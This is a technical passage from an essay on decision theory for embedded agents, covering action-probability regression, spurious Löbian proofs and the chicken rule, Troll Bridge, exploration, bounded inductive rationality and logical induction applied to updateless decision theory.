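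The regression assigns a number u*ₐ to each action and predicts the utility of each world by averaging these numbers with the weights p. It chooses the numbers that minimise the expected squared error, E[(u − pᵀu*)²]. Here pᵀu* means the sum of pₐu*ₐ over all the actions. Setting the derivative to zero gives

E[ppᵀ] u* = E[up]

where ppᵀ is the matrix whose entries are the products of pairs of action probabilities.

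If the agent is deterministic, this reduces to ordinary conditioning. In each world, one entry of p is 1 and the others are 0, so the product of any two different entries is 0. The matrix E[ppᵀ] then has the probabilities P(a) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The equation for each action becomes P(a)u*ₐ = E[upₐ], so u*ₐ is E(u | a) whenever P(a) is positive.

### What the regression recommends to the driver

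Suppose that the driver's prior makes his probability c of continuing uniform between 0 and 1. Then p = (c, 1 − c) and u = 4c − 3c². Both E[c²] and E[(1 − c)²] are 1/3, E[c(1 − c)] is 1/6, E[uc] is 7/12 and E[u(1 − c)] is 5/12. The equations are

u*(continue)/3 + u*(exit)/6 = 7/12

u*(continue)/6 + u*(exit)/3 = 5/12

| | Continue | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Ratio E[u pₐ] / E[pₐ] | 7/6 | 5/6 |
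| Actual value of always doing it | 1 | 0 |

The regression overestimates both pure policies by 1/2. It gets the difference between them right, while the ratio shrinks that difference to 1/3. But getting the difference right depends on the prior being symmetric around 1/2. If the driver is already confident that he usually continues, and c is uniform between 2/3 and 1, the regression gives about 1.06 for continuing and 2.06 for exiting. The higher value for exiting is good advice if he reads it as "exit a little more often", since the best value of c is 2/3, but it is too high by more than 2 as an estimate of what he would get by always exiting.

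The errors come from fitting a straight line to a curve. The regression assigns a randomised policy the weighted average of the values of its actions. This assumes betweenness and independence for mixtures, and both fail in the driver's problem. The regression never assigns a mixture a higher value than the best pure action, so an agent that used it to choose among policies would have no reason to pick c = 2/3.

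The regression works well when utility is linear in the action probabilities. For the predictor that fills the box with probability r, it gives exactly 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, as long as the prior allows at least two values of r. The ratio instead gives 667,000 and 334,000 when r is uniform.

The result is stranger when the predictor punishes randomising. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to one-box, two-box or toss a fair coin. The regression gives one-boxing a value of about 833,000 and two-boxing a value of about −166,000, although no choice in the problem can lose money. The low payoff from tossing a coin pulls the line down so far that it is below zero at two-boxing. An agent that conditions on each policy gets the correct values of 1,000,000 for one-boxing, 1,000 for two-boxing and 500 for tossing the coin.

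### When the regression has one solution

The equation has a unique solution only if the matrix E[ppᵀ] has an inverse. This replaces the requirement in ordinary conditioning that the condition have positive probability. With two actions, the matrix has an inverse unless the agent is certain of its own action probabilities. If the driver is sure that he continues with probability 2/3, the two equations reduce to one:

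(2/3) u*(continue) + (1/3) u*(exit) = 4/3

Values of 2 and 0 satisfy this, as do 1 and 2, so the regression doesn't determine which action is better, even though he has a positive probability of taking each one. With more actions, the matrix has no inverse whenever some fixed weighted sum of the action probabilities, with weights not all zero, is certain to be zero. For example, this happens if the agent is sure that two of its actions are equally likely.

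The regression therefore depends more than UDT 1.1 on the probabilities that Spohn and Levi reject. UDT 1.1 can take its conditional expectations as basic and leave the probabilities of its policies undefined, but the regression needs a prior over the agent's own action probabilities, and changing that prior can change which action looks best.

The proposal is part of a larger theory for agents with limited computing power. An optimal predictor is an efficient algorithm for estimating some quantity, such that no other efficient algorithm has a noticeably smaller average squared error. The algorithms may use a short random string, called advice, as well as their ordinary input, so an agent that relies on them can behave randomly even if nobody intended it to. The theory therefore needs to assign values to the actions of randomised programs.

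Such an agent can't calculate E[ppᵀ] and E[up] exactly, but it can estimate the quantities inside them with optimal predictors and solve the equation using the estimates. The proposal includes a proof that, under technical conditions, the result is close to the best prediction of utility that any efficient algorithm could make from the action probabilities. Any two such results also give nearly the same value for each action, provided the estimated matrix stays far enough from being singular. As the agent becomes surer of its own probabilities, the matrix gets closer to being singular and the guarantee weakens.

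## Actions the agent can tell it will not take

If an agent assigns probability zero to policy π, E(u | π* = π) is undefined, so the agent has no value for π to compare with the values of other policies.

This can happen to Dai's agent, a deterministic program that can read its own source code. Suppose its prior also includes every logical consequence of what it knows, an idealisation known as logical omniscience. The source code implies that the program follows one particular policy, so that policy has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. Suppose the agent then faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has a perfect copy of it. If its program takes one box, it values one-boxing at 1,000,000, and the value of taking both is undefined. If its program takes both, it values two-boxing at 1,000, and the value of taking one is undefined. Either way, the agent ranks its own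 policy highest because no other policy has a defined value.

The Jeffrey-Bolker axioms allow an agent to assign probability zero to the policies it rejects. In their algebra, a proposition with probability zero is the same as the contradiction F, so the rejected policies drop out of the ranking, as austerity requires. The remaining propositions can satisfy all four axioms, but they don't help the agent choose a policy.

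Treating conditional expectations as basic let us do without act probabilities earlier, but it doesn't help when the agent can prove that it won't follow a policy. A logically omniscient agent treats logically equivalent propositions alike, and the proposition that it will follow any such policy is equivalent to a contradiction. If it can choose $1, $5 or $10 and can prove that it will take the $5, it has to give taking the $1 and taking the $10 the same value.

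*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers making the agent uncertain about what it will do, but finds this unsatisfactory. Suppose that an agent will take $5 instead of $10 unless a cosmic ray hits its hardware, and that repairing the damage would cost $8. Conditional on taking the $10, the agent needs the repair and ends up with $2, so taking the $5 looks better. The conditional expectation is defined, but it includes the cost of repairing damage that taking the $10 would not cause.

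### Choosing between $5 and $10 by proof

Vladimir Slepnev modelled UDT with proofs instead of probabilities. In his model, U is a program that computes the payoff, and A is the agent's program, which U calls. The agent knows the source code of both. For each action a, it looks for a proof of "if A() = a, then U() = u" for some value u, then takes the action with the highest u. The proofs can use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers strong enough to describe what programs do.

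Suppose U pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. Both statements are easy to prove from U's code. But "if" here is the material conditional that caused trouble in the Happy Dance problem, so a statement of this form is true whenever its first half is false. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, it therefore also proves "if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is 0".

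Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, shows how such a spurious proof can make itself true. His argument uses Löb's theorem, which applies to any statement X: if PA proves "if X is provable, then X is true", then PA proves X. Suppose the agent tries possible payoffs for each action one by one, and stops at the first it can prove. For the $5 it tries 5 first, and for the $10 it tries 0 first. Let X be "A takes the $5". PA can then reason as follows:

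1. If A takes the $5, the payoff is 5, and A finds the proof of this.
2. Suppose X is provable. Then it is also provable that A does not take the $10.
3. It is therefore provable that if A takes the $10, the payoff is 0.
4. A tries 0 first for the $10, so it finds this proof and stops before it gets to 10.
5. A compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5, so X is true.

PA has now proved that if X is provable, X is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. If PA proves only truths, the agent takes the $5. The agent has not relied on any false statement. "If A takes the $10, the payoff is 0" is true because A doesn't take the $10.

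Step 4 requires the agent to know the order in which it will find proofs. But the agent can also get a spurious proof from another program. Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, describes such a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) and credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A second program searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. If the program finds such a proof, it gives it to the agent, which checks the proof and takes action 1. So if the proof exists, the agent takes action 1, which makes the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore does exist. This means an agent can't trust a proof searcher just because all its proofs are valid.

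Slepnev adds that this could happen by accident. If U runs a long calculation before returning the 10, the ordinary proof that the other action is better gets longer, while the spurious proof can ignore the calculation. An agent that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs may find the spurious proof first.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair in which the agent, before looking for payoffs, checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. This rule is known as playing chicken with the universe. The $5 argument now fails at step 5, because a proof that the agent takes the $5 would also yield a proof that it doesn't take the $10, and the agent would respond by taking the $10. If PA proves only truths, it never proves that the agent won't take an action, so the agent never has to act on the rule.

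*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) combines this rule with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will stop. The agent can use it to find out whether a statement has a proof of any length. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, PA proves from the code of U that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 and two-boxing yields 1,000. Suppose PA also proved that one-boxing yields 42. Since one action can't have two payoffs, PA would then prove that the agent doesn't one-box. By the rule, the agent would immediately one-box, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, the agent therefore finds just the two correct payoffs and takes one box.

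No real computer can have a halting oracle. An earlier version of the model avoided the need for one by limiting the length of proofs, but Slepnev objected that the limit was a "magic constant" that wasn't part of the problem. Even with an oracle, Slepnev's agent needs a provable payoff for each action, and there may not be one when two different programs play against each other. He had a solution for a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, but not for asymmetric games.

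Benson-Tilsen complains that an agent following the chicken rule seems to sabotage its self-knowledge on purpose, and he doesn't know whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule may also work less well with probabilities. In one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, a rule of taking any action that has probability zero may guarantee only that each action has an infinitesimal probability, one smaller than every positive real number.

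He also asked whether a better search order could replace the rule. He worked out exactly what an agent will do if it has an oracle and knows its own search order. In the choice between $5 and $10, it takes the $5 only when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5. If it tries 0 first for both actions, it takes the $10, but only because it finds a spurious proof that taking the $5 would yield 0.

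To be sure of the best payoff whatever the true payoffs are, the agent must start by assigning the highest possible payoff to every action. This is the chicken rule in another form, because if PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record the highest possible payoff for that action and have a reason to take it. Benson-Tilsen regards this as small but real evidence that logically omniscient agents may have to limit their self-knowledge.

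### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule keeps rejected actions possible by giving the agent an odd reason to take them. Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits all its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows how this can mislead an agent that wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0, but if the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10.

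In the purely logical version, the bad reason is that PA is inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a particularly simple agent for this kind of problem, which takes the risky action only if PA proves that it yields 10. We can reason within PA about what happens if this agent crosses:

1. The agent has found a proof that crossing yields 10.
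2. PA can check that the program finds this proof and crosses, so PA also proves that the agent crosses and gets 10.
3. A crossing agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can do this only if it is inconsistent.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge.

PA therefore proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent does not cross. That choice is defensible, because the agent could not prove that crossing was safe. But it bothers Demski that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

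In the probabilistic version, the agent's decision itself looks like a mistake. The agent assigns probability zero to anything it can refute. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, stays if it assigns probability zero to staying, and otherwise takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, staying if there is a tie. If the agent crosses because of the first rule, the troll blows up the bridge.

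Let X be "if I cross, I get −10", and suppose that X is provable. If the probability of crossing is positive, crossing then has an expected utility of −10 and the agent stays. So if the agent does cross, it must be because it gave crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that if X is provable, X is true, and Löb's theorem again makes X provable. The agent is certain that crossing yields −10, no matter how unlikely it thinks a fault in its logic is. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

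A commenter thought this reasoning was sane, because an agent that crossed would have proved its own consistency and so would be inconsistent. Demski replied by comparing the agent to a chess player who evaluates a move by assuming that only a lunatic would make it, and would play the rest of the game badly. Such a player may reject a good move just because they don't expect to make it. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", since the agent avoids an action because it would be evidence of a fault in itself.

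An agent without the chicken rule may believe spurious proofs about the actions it rejects, while an agent with the rule may see those actions as signs of its own irrationality. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposed letting an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones in hypothetical cases such as Troll Bridge, while keeping the two equal in real situations. He had not yet found a way to construct such an agent.

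### Random exploration

We could also have the agent explore, which means acting at random with a small probability ε. Every action then has a positive probability, so all the conditional expectations exist. An agent that faces similar problems repeatedly also sees what each action leads to. Demski regards exploration as a close relative of the chicken rule. The agent can take an action when the action's probability is zero, when it is below ε, or at random with probability ε.

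An agent that explores 1% of the time over 10,000 decisions will act at random about 100 times, and one of those actions could be disastrous. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers it a more serious problem that the agent can take an action in two ways, by choosing it or by exploring, and that these may have different consequences.

Newcomb's problem shows how much this matters. Suppose the predictor knows what the agent will choose when it deliberates but can't foresee its random actions. An agent that normally takes one box finds the million there even when it takes both at random:

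| The agent normally takes | E(u given one box) | E(u given both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | 0 | 1,000 |

Taking both looks better by 1,000 in each row, so an agent that follows EDT switches to two-boxing and keeps doing it. Garrabrant argues that, for the same reason, an evidential agent that explores would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that is trying to imitate it. The agent would do better to condition on "I deliberately take one box", but once it is sure that it will deliberately take both, that proposition has probability zero again.

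Small probabilities also magnify errors. As *musings on exploration* points out, a conditional estimate divides by the probability of the condition, so any error in the numerator is divided by that probability too. If utilities run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.001 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimate for an action the agent takes 1% of the time.

A troll can take advantage of exploration by blowing up the bridge only when the agent crosses at random. Staying is worth 0.5, crossing safely is worth 1, and crossing when the bridge blows up is worth 0. The conditional expected utility of crossing is then the fraction of crossings that are deliberate. The agent keeps crossing if that fraction is more than half, but if it has only ever crossed at random, it expects a utility of 0 from crossing and stays.

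For an agent that learns only from rewards, the outcome depends on how optimistic it is at first. Demski thinks an agent that also reasons about logic could do worse, because it might cross safely for a long time and then stop once it discovers the Löbian proof. *passing troll bridge* reports that this argument looked doubtful on closer inspection and that some agents of this kind might be able to cross.

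### Beliefs that experience never tests

An agent that doesn't explore can hold almost any belief about the actions it never takes. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, proposed that nobody should be able to systematically correct a learning agent's counterfactual expectations. He conceded that this condition doesn't constrain expectations about actions the agent stops taking. Experience can't correct these expectations, and nobody can exploit them with bets, because bets that depend on an untaken action never pay out.

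*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, asks it for $100 million only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay. Once the request arrives, paying means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one. EDT therefore recommends paying, because the agent then loses $100 million instead of $150 million. CDT recommends refusing, because paying can't prevent a scandal.

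Each agent is right about what follows the action it takes. The agent that pays never refuses, so it never tests its belief that refusing would mean a scandal. Under its prior, UDT calculates that on average a policy of paying costs $100.2 million and a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million, so it refuses. But it can make this comparison only if its prior gives both policies a positive probability.

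Demski mentions a way to fill such gaps and credits it to Jessica Taylor. We can calculate the value of an action for an agent that explores with probability ε, and take the limit as ε goes to zero. In the choice between $5 and $10, taking the $10 is worth 10 for every ε, so the limit is 10. But the limit includes any distortion that exploration causes. If the predictor can't foresee random actions, one-boxing is worth 0 in the limit to an agent that normally takes both boxes. Demski also found no argument that counterfactual beliefs about untaken actions must equal these limits.

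He later approached the same difficulty by asking when we can put an agent into a decision problem. A problem is calibrated for a decision procedure if the beliefs it gives the procedure match what happens when that procedure decides. In the smoking lesion, everyone who follows CDT smokes, whether or not they have the lesion, so smoking is no evidence of a lesion among them and the problem's statistics can't be true of them. Demski doubts that we should criticise CDT for what it does in a problem that can't arise for it. The transparent boxes are different, because we can calculate what will happen to any procedure that faces them.

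One version of this requirement, observation calibration, compares the agent's beliefs after an observation with the statistics of the worlds the problem produces. If a deterministic agent always takes the $5, none of those worlds contains an agent taking the $10. Its calibrated probability of taking the $10 is therefore zero, and EDT can't evaluate that action. So a more accurate prior about a deterministic agent gives it less information about its alternatives. Demski suggests that the definition could change to accommodate EDT, but doesn't settle how. He thinks that if we give up calibration, we should replace it with a guarantee about learning.

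### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) offers such a guarantee. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems, and the theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes, because defining rewards for untaken options can lead to contradictions.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, option a₀ pays 1/2, and option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that chooses a₀ knows that a₁ pays 1 and should prefer it. One that chooses a₁ knows that a₁ pays 0 and should prefer a₀. So no deterministic agent can know what both options pay and also choose the better one.

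Instead of comparing the two options, their agent makes a choice in each round and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its total shortfall in those tests, promises minus rewards, grows without limit.

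Choosing a₀ always yields 1/2, so the agent can reject the hypothesis "choose a₀ and get 1/2" only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent must therefore estimate its reward to be at least 1/2, and to avoid overestimating, it must also receive at least 1/2 on average. Since a₁ yields nothing whenever the agent chooses it, the agent must choose a₀ in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

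The same argument solves the problem of choosing between $5 and $10. Even if the agent finds a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, it has to test a hypothesis that predicts $10 from taking it, and it will find that the hypothesis is right. The agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is accurate.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computable agents can meet these conditions for suitable sets of hypotheses. In their construction, hypotheses bid for control of each decision by promising a reward. The winner pays the amount it promised and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances whose total grows without limit, so the agent will eventually give it another chance.

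Oesterheld and colleagues don't require the agent to randomise. Many learning theories require an agent to minimise regret, the amount by which another option would have done better. In the adversarial offer, an agent that always chooses a₀, or always chooses a₁, has a regret of 1/2 in every round. An agent with a source of independent randomness could reduce its regret by randomising, but Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can mean minimising the rewards an agent actually gets.

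The guarantee applies only in the long run and doesn't remove the distortion that trolls exploit. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses merely to test a hypothesis, the hypothesis "cross and get 1" keeps failing its tests. An agent that stays except when testing then meets both conditions, but an agent that always crosses deliberately and gets 1 also meets them.

The theory is also not updateless, because the agent learns to maximise its reward in the current round. If it faces a choice only after Omega's coin has landed heads, refusing to pay always brings a higher reward than paying. It could learn to pay if it instead chose a whole policy before the flip in each round.

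### Which axiom gives way

Suppose an agent is sure that it will take $10 rather than $5. Each repair treats the rejected option differently:

| Repair | The rejected option | What gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the ranking | Is the same as a contradiction | No axiom, but nothing is left to compare |
| Give it a value as a limit of exploration | Has a value but no probability | Averaging |
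| Play chicken, leaving it an infinitesimal probability | Has a value and almost no probability | Continuity |
| Play chicken, using proofs alone | Has a provable payoff | Ordering, because the ranking is incomplete |
| Explore at random | Has a small positive probability | No axiom, but taking an option no longer means choosing it |
| Learn by testing hypotheses | Has no defined reward | Ordering, because the ranking is incomplete |

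Averaging fails if taking the $5 has a value but probability zero, because "I take the $5 or the $10" is then worth the same as taking the $10.

If taking the $5 has infinitesimal probability, the disjunction can be worth very slightly less than 10, so averaging still holds. But continuity fails for the proposition "I take the $5, or I take the $10 and a coin lands heads n times in a row". As n grows, the proposition narrows to "I take the $5", which is worth 5, so continuity requires its value to approach 5. Its value instead stays close to 10 for every n, because even a long run of heads is far more probable than an infinitesimal.

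An agent that relies on proofs alone can rank "I take the $5" and "I take the $10", but "I take the $5 or the $10" has no single provable payoff. Without probabilities to average the two payoffs, the agent can't rank this option, so completeness fails. Completeness also fails for Oesterheld and colleagues' agent, which estimates the reward for its own choice and assigns no value to the alternatives.

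Exploration satisfies all four axioms. The mistake is treating "I take one box" as a description of choosing one box when the agent takes one box only at random. The axioms constrain how an agent ranks propositions but don't determine which proposition stands for an option.

The agent could instead keep all four axioms by giving up logical omniscience. Until it has worked out what its program will do, it can give every policy a positive probability, but doing so requires it to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that may turn out to be false.

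## Probabilities for logical facts

Before Dai's agent has run its own program, it may be as unsure of the output as we are of a distant digit of π. The ordinary laws of probability do not allow this kind of uncertainty. The assumption that rules it out is built into the objects the agent ranks, so it does not appear among Bolker's four axioms.

### When two sentences express one proposition

Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, not sentences. Two logically equivalent sentences are true in the same possible worlds, so they express the same proposition, which has one probability and one desirability.

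In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) show how demanding this is, using the example φ, "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, then "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" is a theorem, so the laws of probability require the agent to be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, its probability must be zero.

Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that costs $4 and pays $10 if the digit is even. An agent that has not calculated the digit might reasonably assign probability 1/2 to its being even and value the bet at $1. But "the digit is even" is the same proposition as either T or F, so the bet is worth either $6 or −$4, and the agent has to know which. For the same reason, it has to know what its program will output before it can rank the outputs.

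Faster computers would not solve this, because no program can calculate a probability for every sentence of arithmetic while obeying the laws of probability and giving every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) a probability of 1. With such a program, we could go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, always keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. The result would be a computable, consistent theory that extends PA and answers every arithmetical question. Gödel and Rosser proved that no such theory exists.

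A computable agent can meet the weaker requirement of treating propositionally equivalent sentences as the same. Two sentences are propositionally equivalent if the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if" are enough to guarantee that they have the same truth value, as with "φ" and "not not φ". The agent treats simple statements such as "S returns 'one box'" as units and does not need to know which of them are true. It can check equivalence with a truth table, although this may be slow, because a table for 30 units has more than a billion rows.

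The agent can also use what it has proved. For example, once it has proved that S returns exactly one answer, it can delete every row in which S returns two. The axioms of ordering, averaging and impartiality can apply to the remaining algebra. The agent can then rank both "S returns 'one box'" and "S returns 'both boxes'", even though one of them is in fact impossible.

The stronger requirement did have an advantage. Suppose the predictor runs S′, a routine equivalent to S, but the agent has not proved the equivalence. Under the stronger requirement, "S returns 'one box'" and "S′ returns 'one box'" are the same proposition, so the prediction is certain to match the choice. Under the weaker one, they are different propositions, and the agent may treat them as independent. If it gives each output of S′ an even chance, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000, so it takes both boxes.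 Logical correlation under the weaker requirement therefore depends on the agent having good beliefs about mathematics.

### The algebra of arithmetical sentences

Even if an agent had unlimited time to prove theorems, and treated two sentences as the same whenever PA proved them equivalent, its algebra would lack one of the properties that Bolker's theorem requires.

The algebra is atomless. If PA cannot refute φ, adding φ to PA gives a consistent theory. By Gödel and Rosser's incompleteness theorem, there is a sentence ψ that the new theory neither proves nor refutes. "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" are then both consistent with PA, so they divide φ into two nonzero parts.

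But the algebra is not complete. Repeatedly splitting T produces an endless list of mutually exclusive sentences. A complete algebra would contain a disjunction for every selection from this list, such as every second sentence, and different selections would have different disjunctions. Cantor showed that there are more such selections than whole numbers, but there are only as many sentences as whole numbers, because each sentence is a finite string of symbols. Some selections therefore have no disjunction in the algebra.

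An infinite disjunction in the algebra can differ from the sentence that seems to express it. For example, "PA contains a contradiction" seems to express the disjunction of "there is a proof of a contradiction with n symbols" for every n. If PA is consistent, it refutes each of these disjuncts by checking all the proofs of that length, so their disjunction in the algebra is F. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot then refute "PA contains a contradiction", so that sentence is not F.

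If we add only the propositions needed to make the algebra complete, no suitable probability function fits the result. We can list all the consistent sentences and, for the nth, choose a consistent sentence that implies it and has probability below 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, because we can keep splitting. Every consistent sentence is then compatible with at least one chosen sentence, so in this smallest completion the disjunction of the chosen sentences is T, which has probability 1. But their probabilities add up to less than 1/2. This contradicts countable additivity, which Bolker's continuity axiom requires.

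A completion that works has to start from a probability function. We can treat each sentence as the set of complete theories in which it is true, where a complete theory answers every arithmetical question consistently. We then add infinite combinations of these sets, and treat two sets as the same if the difference between them has probability zero. (If a single theory has positive probability, we can divide it with a dart throw, as before.)

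This requires the agent to rank combinations that it cannot write down. It also makes the algebra depend on the probabilities that Bolker's theorem was meant to derive, although this is a minor problem if a designer supplies those probabilities. If we require only, as Joyce does, that the agent's ranking could be extended to a complete algebra, the agent needs to rank only the sentences.

### Logical induction

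A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that an agent that breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit of π can always win money from an agent that has not, but this does not make the agent irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount from the agent while risking a limited amount.

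"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market with a share for every sentence, which pays $1 if the sentence is true. The share's price on day n is the agent's probability for the sentence on that day. A separate process slowly publishes theorems. A trader is a program that places orders each day, with a running time that grows no faster than some power of n.

We can value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that is propositionally consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

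For example, suppose the market always sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Before the statement is proved, the trader has risked only a limited amount. Afterwards, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains another 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit without knowing whether a statement φ is true. If "φ" and "not φ" together cost 80 cents, buying both gains 20 cents.

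The size of a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at every price of the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" by buying below 50 cents, when the sentence is true, and selling at 50 cents or more, when it is false. If the trader's orders vary continuously, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to construct a computable logical inductor, which combines more and more traders into one and searches for prices at which the combined trader makes no trades.

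"Logical Induction" proves that the price a logical inductor assigns to each sentence converges, and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Theorems of PA converge to 1 and refutable sentences to 0. Sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute converge to values strictly between 0 and 1, so even "PA contains a contradiction" keeps some probability.

A logical inductor also learns patterns long before it can check individual cases. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the probabilities the inductor assigns to these three outputs on the nth input eventually add up to about 1, however long the program takes to run. If certain distant digits of π can't be predicted efficiently, the probability it assigns to "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%.

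These guarantees do little to constrain prices on any particular day. We could set every price on day 23 to zero and still have a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the definition is satisfied. Averaging can also fail. Suppose X and Y are mutually exclusive, each has a price of 0.2, and their desirabilities are 10 and 8, but the price of "X or Y" is only 0.3. Dividing 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 by 0.3 gives "X or Y" a desirability of 12, which is higher than either.

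### Conditional prices

Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is needed because the market's prices may not yet follow the logic of "and" for these two sentences, so "φ and ψ" can cost more than ψ. If "φ and ψ" costs 0.12 on day 17 and ψ costs 0.01, the uncapped ratio is 12.

"Logical Induction" proves that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ every day gives a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. This guarantee is reassuring if ψ is consistent with the original theory. If the theory refutes ψ, the extended theory is inconsistent and the guarantee means very little.

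Unfortunately, UDT needs these cases. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that an agent that is part of its environment has to reason about counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with logically impossible premises. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, a mathematician could have said what would follow if the theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything follows from its negation. A logical inductor may have sensible conditional beliefs before it sees a proof, but nobody has shown that it must.

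In the limit, a logical inductor has the same problem as the logically omniscient agent, because it assigns probability zero to every output that S does not give. Before the limit, an agent using the inductor can still compare its options, but its comparisons may violate the laws of probability.

When ψ has a price of zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set the probability of everything given ψ to 1, a convention they chose to simplify their proofs. They calculate the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1 by averaging the prices of "it is above 0", "it is above 1/k", "it is above 2/k" and so on. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, an action with a price of zero would therefore have an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. An agent that used the convention would be eager to take any action it had ruled out, which amounts to "playing chicken with the universe".

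### A mugging on a digit of π

UDT evaluates policies on a prior, but a logical inductor has different beliefs every day. Which day's beliefs should count as the prior?

Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the 87,653rd digit of π. It asks for $10 if the digit is even, and if the digit is odd, it pays $100 to an agent that would have paid. As with the biased coin, a policy of paying is worth 100 − 110q, where q is now the agent's prior probability for "even". Suppose the digit is in fact even. The agent's answer then depends on how long its inductor has been running:

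| Stage of reasoning | Probability of "even" | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| First few days | Arbitrary, say 0.95 | −$4.50 |
| Has learned that such digits are hard to predict | 0.5 | $45 |
| Has calculated the digit | 1 | −$10 |

With a coin, we can use the agent's beliefs from before the flip, which may be sensible. There is no corresponding moment before the digit had a value, and the further back we go in the agent's reasoning, the worse its beliefs become. Demski and colleagues conclude that judgements based on such an agent's initial beliefs will be basically arbitrary. The agent also cannot refuse to use the results of any calculation, because it has to calculate which policy is best. Without that calculation, it could only take some fixed action.

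Some people who would pay when Omega uses a coin would refuse here, because the coin could have landed differently but the digit could not have. They may prefer an agent that updates on its calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it can still cooperate with its copies. Before calculating the digit, it could bind itself to pay if it expected to meet Omega.

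### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Updating on calculations has a higher cost when the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2010), in the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, included this case of Newcomb's problem in a list of open problems. Thirteen years later, Dai replied in the same discussion that he still considered it open. He explained how the predictor could reason:

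1. The agent follows UDT 1.1, which does not update on observations but does update on logical facts.
2. It has enough computing power to simulate me, so it will find out what I predicted.
3. Whatever I predicted, it will then value two-boxing more highly.
4. I should therefore predict that it will take both boxes.

The agent ends up with $1,000. An agent with less computing power, unable to run the simulation, might have won the million.

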